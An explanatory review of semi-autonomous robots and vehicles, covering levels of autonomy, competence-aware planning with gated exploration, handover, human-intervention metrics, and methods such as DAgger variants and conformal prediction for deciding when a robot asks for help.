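# Semi-autonomous robots that need less human help over time: learning, handover, trust and oversight

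## What is a semi-autonomous system, and what does it mean to need people less?

A semi-autonomous system is a machine that can act alone under some conditions but may need a person's help to reach its goal. Examples include robot vacuum cleaners, planetary rovers, delivery robots and cars with automated driving features. Zilberstein set out this definition in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2015) and observed that many of the machines engineers call autonomous are semi-autonomous. For example, a Roomba vacuum cleaner can get stuck in a tight corner, reach a staircase it cannot climb, or detect a sensor fault that only a technician can repair.

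People can help because their abilities differ from the machine's. A driver may interpret a traffic scene better than a car's sensors do. A person can climb stairs and can usually remove a stuck light bulb without breaking it. Zilberstein leaves out safety devices that briefly take control to prevent a crash, because he is interested in systems where control routinely passes between person and machine.

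Designers want such machines to need less help as they improve. Researchers draw on robotics, automated planning (the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing actions in advance) and human factors (the study of how people work with machines). They investigate how a machine can learn its own limits, when it should request help, how a person can take control in time, and how much evidence justifies watching the machine less.

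### A delivery robot and some planning terms

Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, simulated a robot that carries packages across a university campus. It has to navigate crosswalks, which may have no, light or heavy traffic, and doors, which come in three colours. Some crosswalks have poor visibility, but the robot's model of the world does not include visibility. The robot can detect a door's colour, but the meaning of the colours changes from one building to the next. It can learn these distinctions only from how people respond to it.

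A *state* describes the situation at one moment, including everything the robot's planner takes into account, such as the robot's position and the amount of traffic. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Unlike a fixed list of steps, it covers whatever happens along the way, such as a van arriving when the robot is about to cross.

A *Markov decision process* is the mathematical model that planners use to find a good policy. It consists of the states, the actions, the cost of each action, and the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and not on how the robot got there. If C(s, a) is the cost of action a in state s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, then the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal from s is

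V(s) = the minimum over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words, the best action is the one with the lowest total of immediate cost and expected cost from then on.

In an example with invented numbers, the robot is at a crosswalk in heavy traffic. Crossing takes one minute once the road is clear, and the rest of the trip takes ten. A detour through a car park avoids the crosswalk and makes the whole remaining trip 16 minutes. If the traffic has a one in four chance of clearing in any minute, the robot will wait four minutes on average, for a total of 15, so the best policy is to wait. If the chance is one in ten, the average wait is ten minutes and the total is 21, so the best policy is to take the detour.

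The planner can only respond to differences that its model's states include. If two crosswalks differ only in visibility, and the model leaves out visibility, the planner will pick the same action at both.

### Planning with and without people

Zilberstein calls a system *type I* if its planner leaves out anything a human might do. His household example is the Roomba. Its plans cannot include somebody carrying it upstairs, so it cannot work out that it could clean the upper floor.

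His other example is the Curiosity rover on Mars. The rover can stop when its wheels meet unusual resistance or it detects certain other irregularities. It then reports to Earth and waits in a "safe mode" while engineers assess the situation and write a new plan. Curiosity is in the same class as a vacuum cleaner, even though many people work on it, because the classification is about a system's own planning and those people work outside it.

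A *type II* system includes human actions in its plans. A type II Roomba could text its owner to ask to be moved to the second floor, and include that move in its plan for finishing the job. For the delivery robot, "ask a remote worker" would become another action, with its own cost and its own probabilities that the worker answers at once, late, or wrongly. Those probabilities are hard to estimate. Zilberstein points out that nobody has a complete working model of human cognition, and that people learn, get tired, need time to switch tasks, and make mistakes even when they are skilled.

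He then asks what happens if the person is slow. A system is in a *live state* if it can still reach its goal, with human help if necessary, and at a *dead end* if it can't reach the goal even with help. A rover that has drained its battery and can't recharge is at a dead end, whereas a rover in safe mode stays live by keeping its battery charged and its radio on. A type I system can't guarantee by its own reasoning that it will stay live, because that depends on human actions its model doesn't include. Its designers can sometimes show from outside the system that it will.

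A *strong* semi-autonomous system is a type II system that always stays in a safe state, even when people respond late or make mistakes. Every other type II system is *weak*. To make a system strong, Zilberstein suggests letting it idle, which gives people more time, and letting it override actions that would lead to a dead end. He also proposes a planner that prioritizes staying live over reaching the goal efficiently.

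Overriding is the more contentious of these because it lets the machine make the final decision when a person makes a mistake. Basich and colleagues instead assume that the human is always the authority.

Whether a system is strong also depends on what its designer assumes about people. Zilberstein assumes that they act eventually. If a designer assumes a reply within ten minutes and the remote worker goes away for an hour, the guarantee no longer holds. A live state can also be unsafe. A delivery robot that stops halfway over a crosswalk can still deliver its package once somebody moves it, so it is live by the bare definition, unless its model includes the chance that a car will hit it. Such machines therefore need a *fallback*, something they do to stay safe when nobody responds. The delivery robot, for example, might return to the kerb.

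### Levels of autonomy

A robot can be steered by a person, work without one, or operate under an arrangement in between. A *level of autonomy* specifies the limits on what the robot may do alone and the person's role. Basich and colleagues use four levels.

| Level | The person's role | The robot at a crosswalk |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Driving | A person steers it across |
| Verified | Approving each action | It stops, asks, and crosses only after a yes |
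| Supervised | Watching, ready to override | It crosses while a person watches |
| Unsupervised | Absent | It crosses alone |

A level of autonomy applies to an action in a particular situation rather than to the robot as a whole. Basich and colleagues designed a competence-aware system that learns which level is most efficient for each action. At first, their simulated robot acts unsupervised on open paths, but at crosswalks and doors a person must take over or approve what it does.

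A higher level of autonomy doesn't always reduce human work, because it can lead to so many interventions that a lower level would take less work overall. A lower level isn't always safer either, because asking for approval is safe only where waiting is safe. In a second simulation by Basich and colleagues, a car passes an obstacle by edging into the oncoming lane. It can stop and ask before it moves out, but it can't wait for an answer once it is in the other lane, so at first the only levels available there are manual driving and supervision.

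The car industry has its own scale, maintained by the engineering body SAE International. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (September 2026), runs from Level 0, no driving automation, to Level 5, automated driving in all conditions in which humans can drive. At Level 1 the car supports steering or speed, and at Level 2 it supports both, with a driver who supervises continually. At Level 3 the car drives itself under defined conditions, but a person must take over after an alert or an evident malfunction. At Level 4 the conditions are still limited, but no person has to take over to reduce risk. These are SAE's simplified descriptions, not its formal definitions.

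Levels 1 and 2 correspond roughly to supervised autonomy, and Levels 4 and 5 to unsupervised autonomy. The SAE scale has no level at which a person approves each action. Level 3 doesn't fit any of the four roles well, because the person need not watch all the time but must be ready to drive. An article in SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), explains the boundary between Levels 3 and 4. After a system failure, a Level 3 car may be able to pull over by itself, but it can't guarantee this, for example on a bridge with no shoulder. A Level 4 car must perform the fallback automatically, which puts Level 4 close to Zilberstein's idea of a strong system.

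People often misread the SAE levels, perhaps because, as Kim (2026) notes, the media and the public use a standard written for experts. A level applies to whichever feature is switched on, so the same car can operate at different levels during one trip. The level also describes the person's intended role regardless of what they are actually doing, so someone who ignores the road with Level 1 cruise control on is still the driver.

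Manufacturers do not have to move up through the levels in order. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the updated 7 Series, and analysts expect Mercedes-Benz to do much the same with the S-Class and EQS. The reasons include high cost, weak demand and liability, which falls on the manufacturer from Level 3 upwards. Both companies are now selling more advanced Level 2 systems, in which the driver remains responsible throughout.

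Even at the top of the scale, a car with no driver can depend on staff. In August 2026, AVSC (2026), an industry consortium affiliated with SAE, published guidance on training the remote assistants who support Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles.

### Two meanings of handing over control

People use the phrase "handing over control" for two processes that take very different amounts of time.

A *handover* is a transfer of control between a person and a machine that takes seconds or minutes, and it can go in either direction. A car loses track of the lane markings and prompts the driver to take the wheel, or a driver on the motorway switches the automation back on. In *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein treat passing control quickly, safely and smoothly as a planning problem in its own right. How well a handover works depends largely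 on how long the person needs to understand the situation.

The other kind of change takes weeks or months. A company might at first let its car drive itself only on highways, in daylight and clear weather, then extend the permission as experience accumulates. A *withdrawal of supervision* is a lasting decision that people no longer need to watch or approve a certain kind of action. It moves authority towards the machine, whereas an urgent handover usually moves control towards the person.

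Basich and colleagues leave the mechanics of handover out of their model so that they can concentrate on levels of autonomy. That is reasonable for the mathematics, but in operation the level of autonomy affects the handover. Once an operator lets a delivery robot cross roads unsupervised, any later call for help reaches somebody who was busy with something else. A botched handover is usually obvious within moments, while withdrawing supervision too early can look like a success for months, until the robot meets a situation it can't handle.

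### Measuring reliance on people

*Reliance on humans* means the amount of human work that a system needs. It can be measured by counting *interventions*, the occasions when a person corrects, overrides or takes over from the machine, per hour or per mile. Another measure is the number of *queries*, or requests for help that the machine makes. Some researchers use the term "bother cost" for how often or for how long a machine asks for help. *Attention time* is the number of minutes a person spends on the machine, including minutes of watching in which nothing happens. *Neglect time* is how long a request can go unanswered before performance drops below some threshold. Companies with fleets also count staff per machine.

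These measures can move in different directions. In one experiment, Basich and colleagues had the simulated robot repeat a single delivery task and recorded the percentage of its actions at each level. The last column below gives the total for the three levels that involve a person.

| Delivery | Person drives | Person approves | Person watches | Person absent | Person involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
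| First | 12.5 | 45.8 | 0.0 | 41.7 | 58.3 |
| 25th | 25.0 | 12.5 | 50.0 | 12.5 | 87.5 |
| 100th | 18.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 18.2 |
| 150th | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 87.5 | 12.5 |

By the 25th delivery, requests for approval had fallen from 45.8% of actions to 12.5%, but the share of actions that a person was driving or watching had risen from one eighth to three quarters. Counting only approvals would miss this increase. By the 150th delivery, nobody was approving or watching actions, and the share that a person had to perform by hand was exactly what it had been at the start. These figures come from one task in one simulation and measure shares of actions, not minutes of work. Basich and colleagues say that the two middle levels, approval and watching, disappeared because of the costs in this particular setting.

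Other measures can also mislead. A supervised robot may go a whole day without an intervention and still require someone to watch it the whole time. Interventions per mile will fall if the operator sends the robot through the car park instead of over the crosswalk, even though the robot is no better at crossing roads. A company can reduce staff per machine by letting requests wait longer, without changing the robots.

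Query counts are especially hard to interpret. Suppose two delivery robots never ask for help at crosswalks, so both have a query count of zero. One crosses well, but the other's model doesn't include visibility, so it treats a blind bend like a clear road. As Zilberstein notes, a type I system may or may not be able to recognise the conditions in which it can't operate alone. To tell the two robots apart, someone has to look at collisions, near misses, and the moments when a person watching would have stepped in. If an engineer then adds visibility to the second robot's model, it may start asking for help at the blind bend, and this improvement would raise its query count.

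## How can a robot learn how much autonomy to use?

Engineers can't reliably set the level of autonomy for every action before they release a robot, because they can't foresee every situation and early tests can make a robot look more competent than it is. Roboticists have therefore long worked on *adjustable autonomy*, sometimes called sliding autonomy, in which the level changes while the robot is working. For example, Chiou and colleagues built a controller that compares a robot's performance with what an expert would be expected to achieve and switches the level accordingly. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2022) note in *Competence-Aware Systems* that much of this work offers only two settings, full human control and full autonomy.

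Their own competence-aware system can have any number of levels of autonomy. The robot records every approval, refusal and override, uses these to estimate how likely each response is at each level in each situation, and takes those estimates into account when planning. It learns where people will let it cross roads, and under what conditions, but it doesn't get better at crossing them. Learning better behaviour from corrections is a separate problem.

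### Three models in one planner

The *domain model* is a Markov decision process that describes the robot's surroundings and the effects of its actions. The designers supply the probabilities and costs, and the robot doesn't revise them.

The *autonomy model* lists the levels of autonomy and the cost of operating at each, such as the time a car spends waiting for a remote worker. It also contains the *autonomy profile*, written κ. For each state and action, κ(s, a) is the set of levels that the robot may currently use. For the campus delivery robot at a crosswalk, κ initially contains only manual control and verified autonomy. Some limits are permanent, such as a law against automated driving in school zones. People can relax others as they gain experience with the robot.

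The *feedback model* describes the person. The four-level version has four signals: the person approves or refuses when the robot asks for approval, and overrides it or does nothing when it acts under supervision. Doing nothing also counts as evidence. The *feedback profile*, λ, gives the probability of each signal for a given state, action and level. The model also includes the cost to the person and a function, τ, that predicts where the robot will end up if the person takes control. The robot doesn't know λ or τ at the start and has to estimate them from its records.

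The planner then chooses an action and a level together. With T again standing for the effects of the robot's own actions, the probability of arriving in state s′ is:

- manual control: τ(s, a, s′)
- verified: λ(approval) · T(s, a, s′), plus λ(refusal) if s′ is the state the robot is already in
- supervised: λ(silence) · T(s, a, s′) + λ(override) · τ(s, a, s′)
- unsupervised: T(s, a, s′)

When the person refuses an action, the robot stays where it was, so if verified autonomy were the only level and the person refused every action, the robot would never reach its goal. Basich and colleagues avoid this by including manual control, which they assume can always complete the task, though possibly at a high cost.

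The state also includes the level the robot used for its last action, because someone who is already watching may respond differently from someone who has just looked up. Including it also means designers can add a small penalty for switching levels, so that the robot doesn't keep changing back and forth.

### Competence is the cheapest level

Basich and colleagues define the system's *competence* for an action as the level with the lowest expected cost, given the person's true feedback:

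χ(s, a) = the level l that minimizes q\*(s, (a, l); λ_H)

Here λ_H is the person's true pattern of responses, which the robot can only estimate, and q\* is the expected total cost of taking action a at level l and then following the best policy.

The costs in one of their simulations, in which a car drives around a town, show how this works. Driving the car costs the person 10, approving an action costs 2, watching costs 1, and being absent costs nothing. A refusal adds 3. An override adds 10, because the person then has to finish the manoeuvre. Suppose the person objects with the same probability p whether the car asks first or acts under supervision. Leaving out the cost of the manoeuvre itself and everything that happens afterwards, the expected costs are

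supervised: 1 + 10p

verified: 2 + 3p

Supervision and asking cost the same when p, the probability that the person objects, is 1/7, or about 14%. If the person objects one time in twenty, supervision costs 1.5 and asking costs 2.15. If the person objects half the time, supervision costs 6 and asking costs 3.5.

Later steps can reverse this result. After an override, the person has completed the manoeuvre, but after a refusal, the car is still at the junction. If the car then has to hand over to the person at a cost of 10, asking costs 2 + 13p in total, which is more than supervision at every value of p. Asking is worthwhile only if the car has a low-cost option after a refusal, such as waiting or taking another road. The planner therefore has to compare the costs of whole trips.

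In this simulation, the two middle levels, approval and supervision, are useful only while the car is learning. Basich and colleagues confirm that neither is ever optimal once the system can predict the person's feedback perfectly. If the person always objects to an action, supervision has a cost of 11, so the cost would be lower if the person drove. If the person never objects, unsupervised driving has a cost of zero.

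The autonomy profile stops the car from driving unsupervised through a crowded junction, because the person hasn't given permission. These costs alone would lead the car to drive unsupervised everywhere, since the simulation assigns no cost to the person for unsupervised driving and assumes that nobody overrides it.

### Asking permission to try a new level

A robot has no record of how people respond at a level of autonomy it has never used, so it can't find the best level without trying new ones. Because random trials would be dangerous, Basich and colleagues propose *gated exploration*, in which the robot needs a person's permission before it adds a level to its profile.

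At each exploration step, the robot picks a level that it already uses for the action or one next to it in the ordering. The probability of picking a level is proportional to e^(−q), where q is its expected cost, so levels with lower expected costs are more likely to be picked. For example, if the choice is between two levels with expected costs of 2 and 4, the robot picks the first about 88% of the time. If the chosen level isn't yet in the profile, the robot asks for permission to add it for that action in that state. The profile stays the same if permission is refused. A car that has rarely been overridden while passing obstacles in clear daylight and light traffic might ask to pass them unsupervised under those conditions.

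A system is *level-safe* if the person would allow every level in its profile. If it starts out level-safe and adds levels only with permission, it stays level-safe, because the person accepts each level it adds. However, a level-safe robot can still hit a car if the person was wrong to let it cross.

Basich and colleagues also prove that a system using gated exploration will eventually operate at its competence in every state. They call this *level-optimality*. The proof relies on several assumptions:

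- The person's responses come from a fixed probability distribution that depends only on the current situation. In the same situation, the person also gives the same response most of the time.
- The robot can reach the best level from its starting profile one step at a time, through levels that the person permits.
- The robot keeps encountering every combination of state and action, without end.

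If the person's feedback follows a fixed distribution, the robot's estimates of it approach the true values as the number of samples grows without limit, by the law of large numbers. Exploration gives the robot some chance of reaching every level of autonomy on the permitted path, including the best one. Once more feedback is expected to be almost no help in choosing a level, the robot stops exploring and uses the level it estimates to be best.

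The second assumption can fail in ordinary situations. Suppose a supervisor would approve each crossing at a quiet crosswalk, or let the delivery robot cross alone, but refuses to stand and watch it. Supervised autonomy lies between those two levels, so the robot can't reach unsupervised autonomy by moving one level at a time, even though the supervisor would accept it.

The third assumption conflicts with efficient planning, because a robot that learns to go round a difficult crosswalk stops collecting feedback there. The theorem also puts no limit on how long learning takes, and convergence doesn't mean that the robot ends up doing much by itself. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) points out that a system can reach level-optimality and still have low competence, in which case it has correctly learned to rely on people most of the time.

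### Results in simulation

The experiments measure level-optimality as the percentage of states in which the robot uses the best level of autonomy. The 2020 paper tested the campus delivery robot and a car passing an obstacle, and the 2022 paper tested another version of the obstacle problem. "Reachable" states are those the robot could enter under its current policy.

| Simulation | Feedback signals | Level-optimality |
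|---|---|---|
| Campus robot, one repeated delivery (2020) | about 275 | nearly 100% of reachable states, about 90% of all states |
| Campus robot, random deliveries (2020) | about 375 | nearly 100% of all states |
| Car passing an obstacle (2020) | fewer than 60 | almost 90% of all states |
| Car passing an obstacle (2022) | slightly more than 100 | 100% of reachable states |

The robot learned quickly when it repeated a single delivery route, but this left gaps in what it learned about the rest of the campus. It got close to 100% in reachable states after about 150 deliveries, and then stopped visiting most of the campus. With random deliveries, it needed about 450 to approach 100% everywhere. Basich and colleagues add that the person did no extra work to provide the signals, which all came from help the robot needed anyway.

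The town simulation in the 2022 paper used a map based on Amherst, Massachusetts. Junctions could have pedestrians, blocked views and up to four other vehicles, and roads could have obstructions. The simulated person followed fixed rules for a share of the time, called *consistency*, and responded at random otherwise. Under one rule, they objected to a right turn only if there was a blocked view, a pedestrian and at least one other vehicle.

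Basich and colleagues ran the simulation with a person whose consistency was 0.8, 0.9 or 1.0, and with one whose consistency started at 0.6 and rose by 0.1 after each trip. In all four cases the car reached the best level in every reachable state. It needed roughly twice as many signals at 0.8 as at 0.9 or 1.0. The improving person was about as easy to learn from as the more consistent ones. On one fixed route, after fewer than 40 signals, the competence-aware car had a clearly lower average cost than a car that always drove under supervision. Over 100 random routes, the number of signals from the person kept growing at a steady rate for the car without the competence model, but not for the car with it.

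The car needed less help partly because it changed its routes. After 100 trips, it tended to avoid downtown Amherst and the university, where pedestrians and blocked views would have required a lot of help. Like the delivery robot's detour through the car park, this saves people work without making the machine better at handling difficult situations.

Software provided all the feedback in these tests, and no person granted permission. In the 2022 experiments, the "gate" added unsupervised autonomy when the robot had selected it for exploration and the likelihood of an override was below a threshold. The threshold was 15% in the town and 5% for passing an obstacle, where mistakes are more dangerous. The tests show that the method can learn a fixed set of rules from noisy responses, but they don't show whether a remote worker would answer the robot's requests carefully.

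### When the robot's model leaves something out

Suppose a robot can push doors open but can't pull them, and its model records only whether a door is open or closed. A supervisor approves ten attempts at push doors and refuses ten at pull doors. The supervisor has been consistent, but the robot has a record of ten approvals and ten refusals for "closed door", so the decisions appear random. It may end up asking for help at every closed door.

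Designers could include every feature that the sensors can detect, but the number of states would grow very fast. Five extra yes-or-no features multiply it by 32. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, in *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement*, start with a small model and add features when the feedback shows that something is missing. The method has four steps:

1. Find the states in which, for at least one action, the robot can't predict any response with high probability. Ignore cases with too little data.
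2. Choose one of these states and search the unused features for those that best separate the person's responses.
3. Retrain the feedback predictor with each candidate feature, or set of features, on part of the data and test it on the rest.
4. Add the best candidate to the model if it improves the predictions by a set margin.

The search can consider sets of features because some are informative only in combination. Rain might matter only at night, for example.

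In a campus simulation, the planner's model initially included only traffic at crosswalks and whether doors were open. The simulated supervisor also considered door size, how the door opened, visibility, and pedestrian traffic, which the robot could infer only from the time of day. The researchers planted misleading clues, such as a building where door colour matched door size perfectly. Over 200 deliveries, the method added all four features it needed and reached roughly 100% level-optimality across all states. A standard competence-aware system started at about 93%, because most states contained no obstacle, and barely improved. It also needed feedback at a constant rate, while the refined system's demand for feedback began to level off.

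The same team tried the method on a TurtleBot3, a small physical robot. At first the robot took the shortest route and needed help with a pull door. After adding door type to its model, it went through a push door but then tried another pull door, because it hadn't yet learned whether door type mattered or only the first door was off limits. It eventually took a longer route that used only push doors. This shows that the method can work on hardware, although the test used only one robot in a simple layout.

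The 2022 paper also tested simulated passengers with different reasons for taking over. A "cautious" passenger disliked snow and rainy nights, a "conscientious" one worried about holding up the car behind, and a "rushed" one disliked waiting. In the obstacle problem, the car with refinement reached the best level in all or nearly all of the states it visited after fewer than 50 signals. Without refinement, the car learned to give control to the person in many situations it could have handled alone.

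The method can find a missing feature only if the robot can detect it or something closely related. It also finds what people react to, which isn't necessarily what makes an action dangerous. The simulated weather had no effect on the car's driving, but the car still had to learn about it because the cautious passenger took over in snow.

### Overrides by two safety drivers

Basich and colleagues analysed overrides by two safety drivers in a prototype automated car. They counted an override each time a driver braked or accelerated while the car was driving under supervision. For each driver, they calculated the correlation between three types of override and 11 features in the car's model.

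The drivers differed; for example, the correlation between one feature and one type of override was −0.146 for the first driver and 0.255 for the second. Basich and colleagues conclude that no single feedback model fits everyone. They also write that no correlation exceeded 0.4 in size, which they take as a sign that it is hard to identify in advance all the features that people use. But in their table, two of the second driver's correlations are larger in size than 0.4, at −0.410 and −0.549.

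The error weakens their second conclusion somewhat, because a correlation of −0.549 is fairly strong for a single feature. Even low correlations wouldn't prove that features were missing. The simulated person in the town objected to right turns only when three conditions occurred together, so each condition alone might correlate weakly with the objections even though the model included all three. A better test would be how well all 11 features together predict overrides on new trips. The analysis is preliminary, and the paper doesn't list the features or give the number of overrides. The difference between the drivers is the more useful finding, because it suggests that a car trained with one supervisor may need to learn again with another.

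### What if the supervisor is wrong?

The main objection to this approach is that, as Basich and colleagues acknowledge, the system is "only as competent as the human authority believes it to be". If the delivery robot can cross safely at a blind bend but the supervisor doubts it and keeps overriding it, the robot will learn to rely on the supervisor there. If the supervisor wrongly thinks the robot can see round the bend, the robot may get permission to cross alone. It would then meet the definitions of level-safe and level-optimal while putting people in danger.

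Basich and colleagues use this definition because it avoids choosing an arbitrary score above which a robot counts as competent. It also lets the robot benefit from people's knowledge of things it can't detect, such as black ice on a pavement, because the robot can obey a limit without understanding the reason for it.

They also reply that supervisors learn as they watch the robot, so their responses should settle into a stable pattern if the robot's abilities stay the same. Early mistakes will matter less as more feedback comes in. They suggest a training period for supervisors and standard criteria for giving feedback.

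This works well for mistakes that supervisors can correct by watching the robot. A nervous supervisor who sees many clean crossings will probably override less. But a stable pattern of responses can still be wrong, especially if the failure is rare and the supervisor hasn't seen it yet. In the town simulation, the person with rising consistency made random errors early on and became perfectly consistent after four trips, so that case doesn't settle the matter. Random errors average out, but a supervisor with a firm false belief makes the same mistake each time, and the robot learns it.

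Too much permission is also harder to correct than too little. A robot that asks too often gives its supervisor regular chances to reconsider, but once it acts unsupervised, there may be nobody there to override it. The gated exploration rule adds levels to the profile but never removes them, so designers need a separate way to withdraw permission after a near miss or a software update. An update matters because the old approvals were based on how the robot behaved before it.

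The refinement method depends even more directly on the supervisor, because it assumes that the person understands the robot well enough to stop it from attempting anything it can't do. Basich and colleagues concede that this may not always be true, and say they are looking at signals a person could use to indicate that they lack knowledge or confidence.

A competence-aware system is therefore a good way to learn what a supervisor will allow, but checking whether the supervisor is right to allow it requires other evidence, such as collisions and near misses.

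### Operators who get tired or busy

A company with a fleet will have several remote workers whose ability to help varies during the day. Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein extend the model to cover this in *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (2023). They accept a criticism by Costen and colleagues that the original version relied on a single person whose performance never varied. In the new version, the state includes information about each operator, such as whether they are busy or tired, and about wider conditions such as the weather and demand from other vehicles.

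In one example, a robot can reach a destination worth 100 points by crossing ice, or one worth 10 points by an easy route. An expert can steer it over the ice but an apprentice can't, and each is on duty half the time. The original model doesn't distinguish between them and represents both as one operator who succeeds on ice about half the time, so the robot always takes the easy route. With the extended model, the robot heads for the better destination when the expert is on duty, and asks for help only on the ice.

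Mahmud and colleagues also simulated a drone that photographs four locations, with an operator who might be available, partly available or busy. The extended system reached 100% level-optimality, compared with 78% for the original. In a separate comparison, both systems already had accurate models of their own competence. The extended system scored lower on the mission itself, with 213 points against 260, but had only about 24 points deducted for human help, compared with 144 for the original. Its net score was therefore higher, at 188 against 116. The original system would score higher if the designers deducted few enough points for an operator's time.

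In a second simulation, with a delivery vehicle, the extended system had a lower average cost on all eight routes and asked its operators for help about half as often. These results assume that the planner can always observe each operator's state. A company can easily tell whether a remote operator is on another call or has a poor connection, but it is harder to tell whether the operator is tired. The model also cannot detect an operator who is alert and available but mistaken about what the vehicle can do.

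## How does a robot know when to ask, and does it ask less as it learns?

Engineers can also use people's corrections as training data to make a robot better at the task itself. The robot acts, a person takes over when something goes wrong, and the engineers retrain the robot's policy on a recording of what the person did. If the training helps, the robot should then need the person less often. Most of the experiments below use robot arms for tasks such as putting cups into bins and folding towels.

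### Small errors lead to unfamiliar states

The simplest way to train a robot arm is to have a person steer it through the task many times, then train a policy to copy them. But skilled people make few mistakes, so their recordings contain few examples of recovering from one. The campus delivery robot, if trained this way, might drift slightly towards the edge of the pavement. The person who drove it never went there, so the policy has no example of steering back and may drift further.

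Errors of this kind grow faster than the length of the task. In an example with invented numbers, a robot has a one in a thousand chance of making a mistake at each step. If it always recovers at once, it spends an average of 0.1 steps in error over a 100-step task and 0.2 over a 200-step task. If it never recovers, the averages are about 4.9 and 18.8, so doubling the length of the task almost quadruples the number of steps spent in error.

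Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a solution in 2011 called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It has four steps:

1. Train a policy on a person's demonstrations.
2. Let the robot follow the policy, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask an expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the existing data, retrain the policy on all of it, and repeat from step 2.

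The training data now covers the states that the robot's own mistakes lead to. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) note in *Q-OIL* that with this kind of feedback, error builds up linearly instead of quadratically, which is the difference between the two cases in the example.

Experts struggle to name the right steering angle for a recorded moment when they aren't driving. Later versions of DAgger therefore let a person take control of the robot, and they differ mainly in how they decide when the person takes over.

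### Who decides when a person steps in?

In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), a person watches the robot and takes over whenever they see fit. This makes good use of the person's knowledge, but someone has to watch the whole time, even if takeovers become rare.

Other methods let the robot ask. EnsembleDAgger trains several models on the same task and requests help when they disagree about what to do next, since they are more likely to disagree in unfamiliar situations. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy point out in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) that uncertainty about which movement to make doesn't always mean the robot will fail, because several movements may work, as when picking up a cup. Models can also agree and be wrong, for example if they all lack the same information.

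ThriftyDAgger allows a limited number of human interventions and decides when to request one by estimating how unfamiliar the robot's state is (novelty) and how likely the robot is to fail from there (risk). A delivery robot needs both estimates because it might handle a new path well but often fail at a crosswalk it knows.

In KnowNo, a language model rates several possible next steps expressed in words, and a statistical method called *conformal prediction* selects the plausible ones. If more than one remains, the robot asks the person to choose. Yuan and colleagues note that KnowNo assumes the robot can carry out the resulting plan. It can therefore detect when an instruction is unclear, but not when the robot lacks the physical skill to carry out the plan.

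### A worked example of conformal prediction

Language models can assign a probability to each option, but they are often overconfident. Conformal prediction compensates by using the probabilities the model gave to the right answer in past cases where that answer is known.

Suppose an arm sorts cups into a clean bin and a dirty bin. Engineers collect nine past instructions and give each a score, which is one minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct option. A high score means that the model thought the right answer was unlikely. In order, the invented scores are

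0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.90

The engineers allow the robot to miss the right option in at most 20% of cases, so the error rate ε is 0.2. With N past cases, the cut-off is the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Here N is 9, so the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.70. The robot keeps every option with a score of 0.70 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.30.

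Yuan and colleagues include a "none of the above" option, which means that none of the movements the robot has planned would do the job. Their rule for asking works like this:

| Situation | Clean bin | Dirty bin | None of the above | Options kept | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the cup in the dirty bin" | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.05 | Dirty | Act |
| "Put the cup in a bin" | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 | Clean, dirty | Ask which bin |
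| "Put the cup in the dirty bin", but every planned movement drops it | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 | None of the above | Ask a person to take over |

If a new case comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are ranked. So there is an 80% chance that it is no higher than the eighth-lowest old score, in which case the robot keeps the right option.

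### What the guarantee doesn't cover

The guarantee applies to the set of options, not to what the robot does when it acts without asking. Suppose the robot receives 100 instructions, asks about 40 and acts on the other 60 without asking. The guarantee allows about 20 misses. If all of them were among the 60, the robot would do the wrong thing a third of the time when it acts alone.

There is also no limit on how many questions the robot asks. A robot that always keeps every option never misses the right one, but it asks about everything. When Yuan and colleagues had the model reason step by step before rating the options, the robot sometimes asked for clarification nearly 100% of the time. They got better results by having the model first list what the user might have meant. For "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", the model has to consider that the user might be left-handed, even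 if all the planned movements go to the hole on the right.

The biggest limitation is that new cases must come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. If the bins, the lighting or the users change, the old scores may no longer be representative, and the calculation doesn't detect this. Retraining causes the same problem because it changes how the robot moves, so Yuan and colleagues recalibrate afterwards. People had to label the right answers for their 80 calibration cases, and an intervention rate doesn't include that work.

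Even within one task, the steps aren't independent, because an early choice affects what the robot sees later. Yuan and colleagues handle this by giving each whole task the score of its worst step. Their guarantee also assumes that the model correctly describes the outcomes of the planned movements.

In *ARMADA*, Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025) tested a failure detector based on conformal prediction. It raised false alarms in a large share of successful runs. They suspect that the arm's random starting positions in a large workspace violated the method's assumptions.

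### Counting questions and takeovers

Yuan and colleagues tested their system on a physical arm that put a cup into one of two bins or inserted a table leg into one of two holes. They also simulated an arm that placed a nut on a peg. Half of the instructions were ambiguous. The table shows the intervention rates.

| Task | Yuan and colleagues | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
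| Table leg | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Simulated nut | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The rate is the share of time steps in which a person controls the robot, averaged over the trials. If the robot only asks a question, that counts as one step, because Yuan and colleagues consider answering easier than taking over.

Counting a question as one step can greatly understate the human time it takes. For example, if a trial lasts 30 seconds and has 300 steps, a question adds 0.003 to the rate. If the person needs five seconds to read and answer it, the true share of the trial is 0.17, which is more than any of the rates for the cup task. HG-DAgger's rate also leaves out human time, because a person has to watch the entire trial. The results show that people spent less time steering the robot, but not how much human time each method needs in total.

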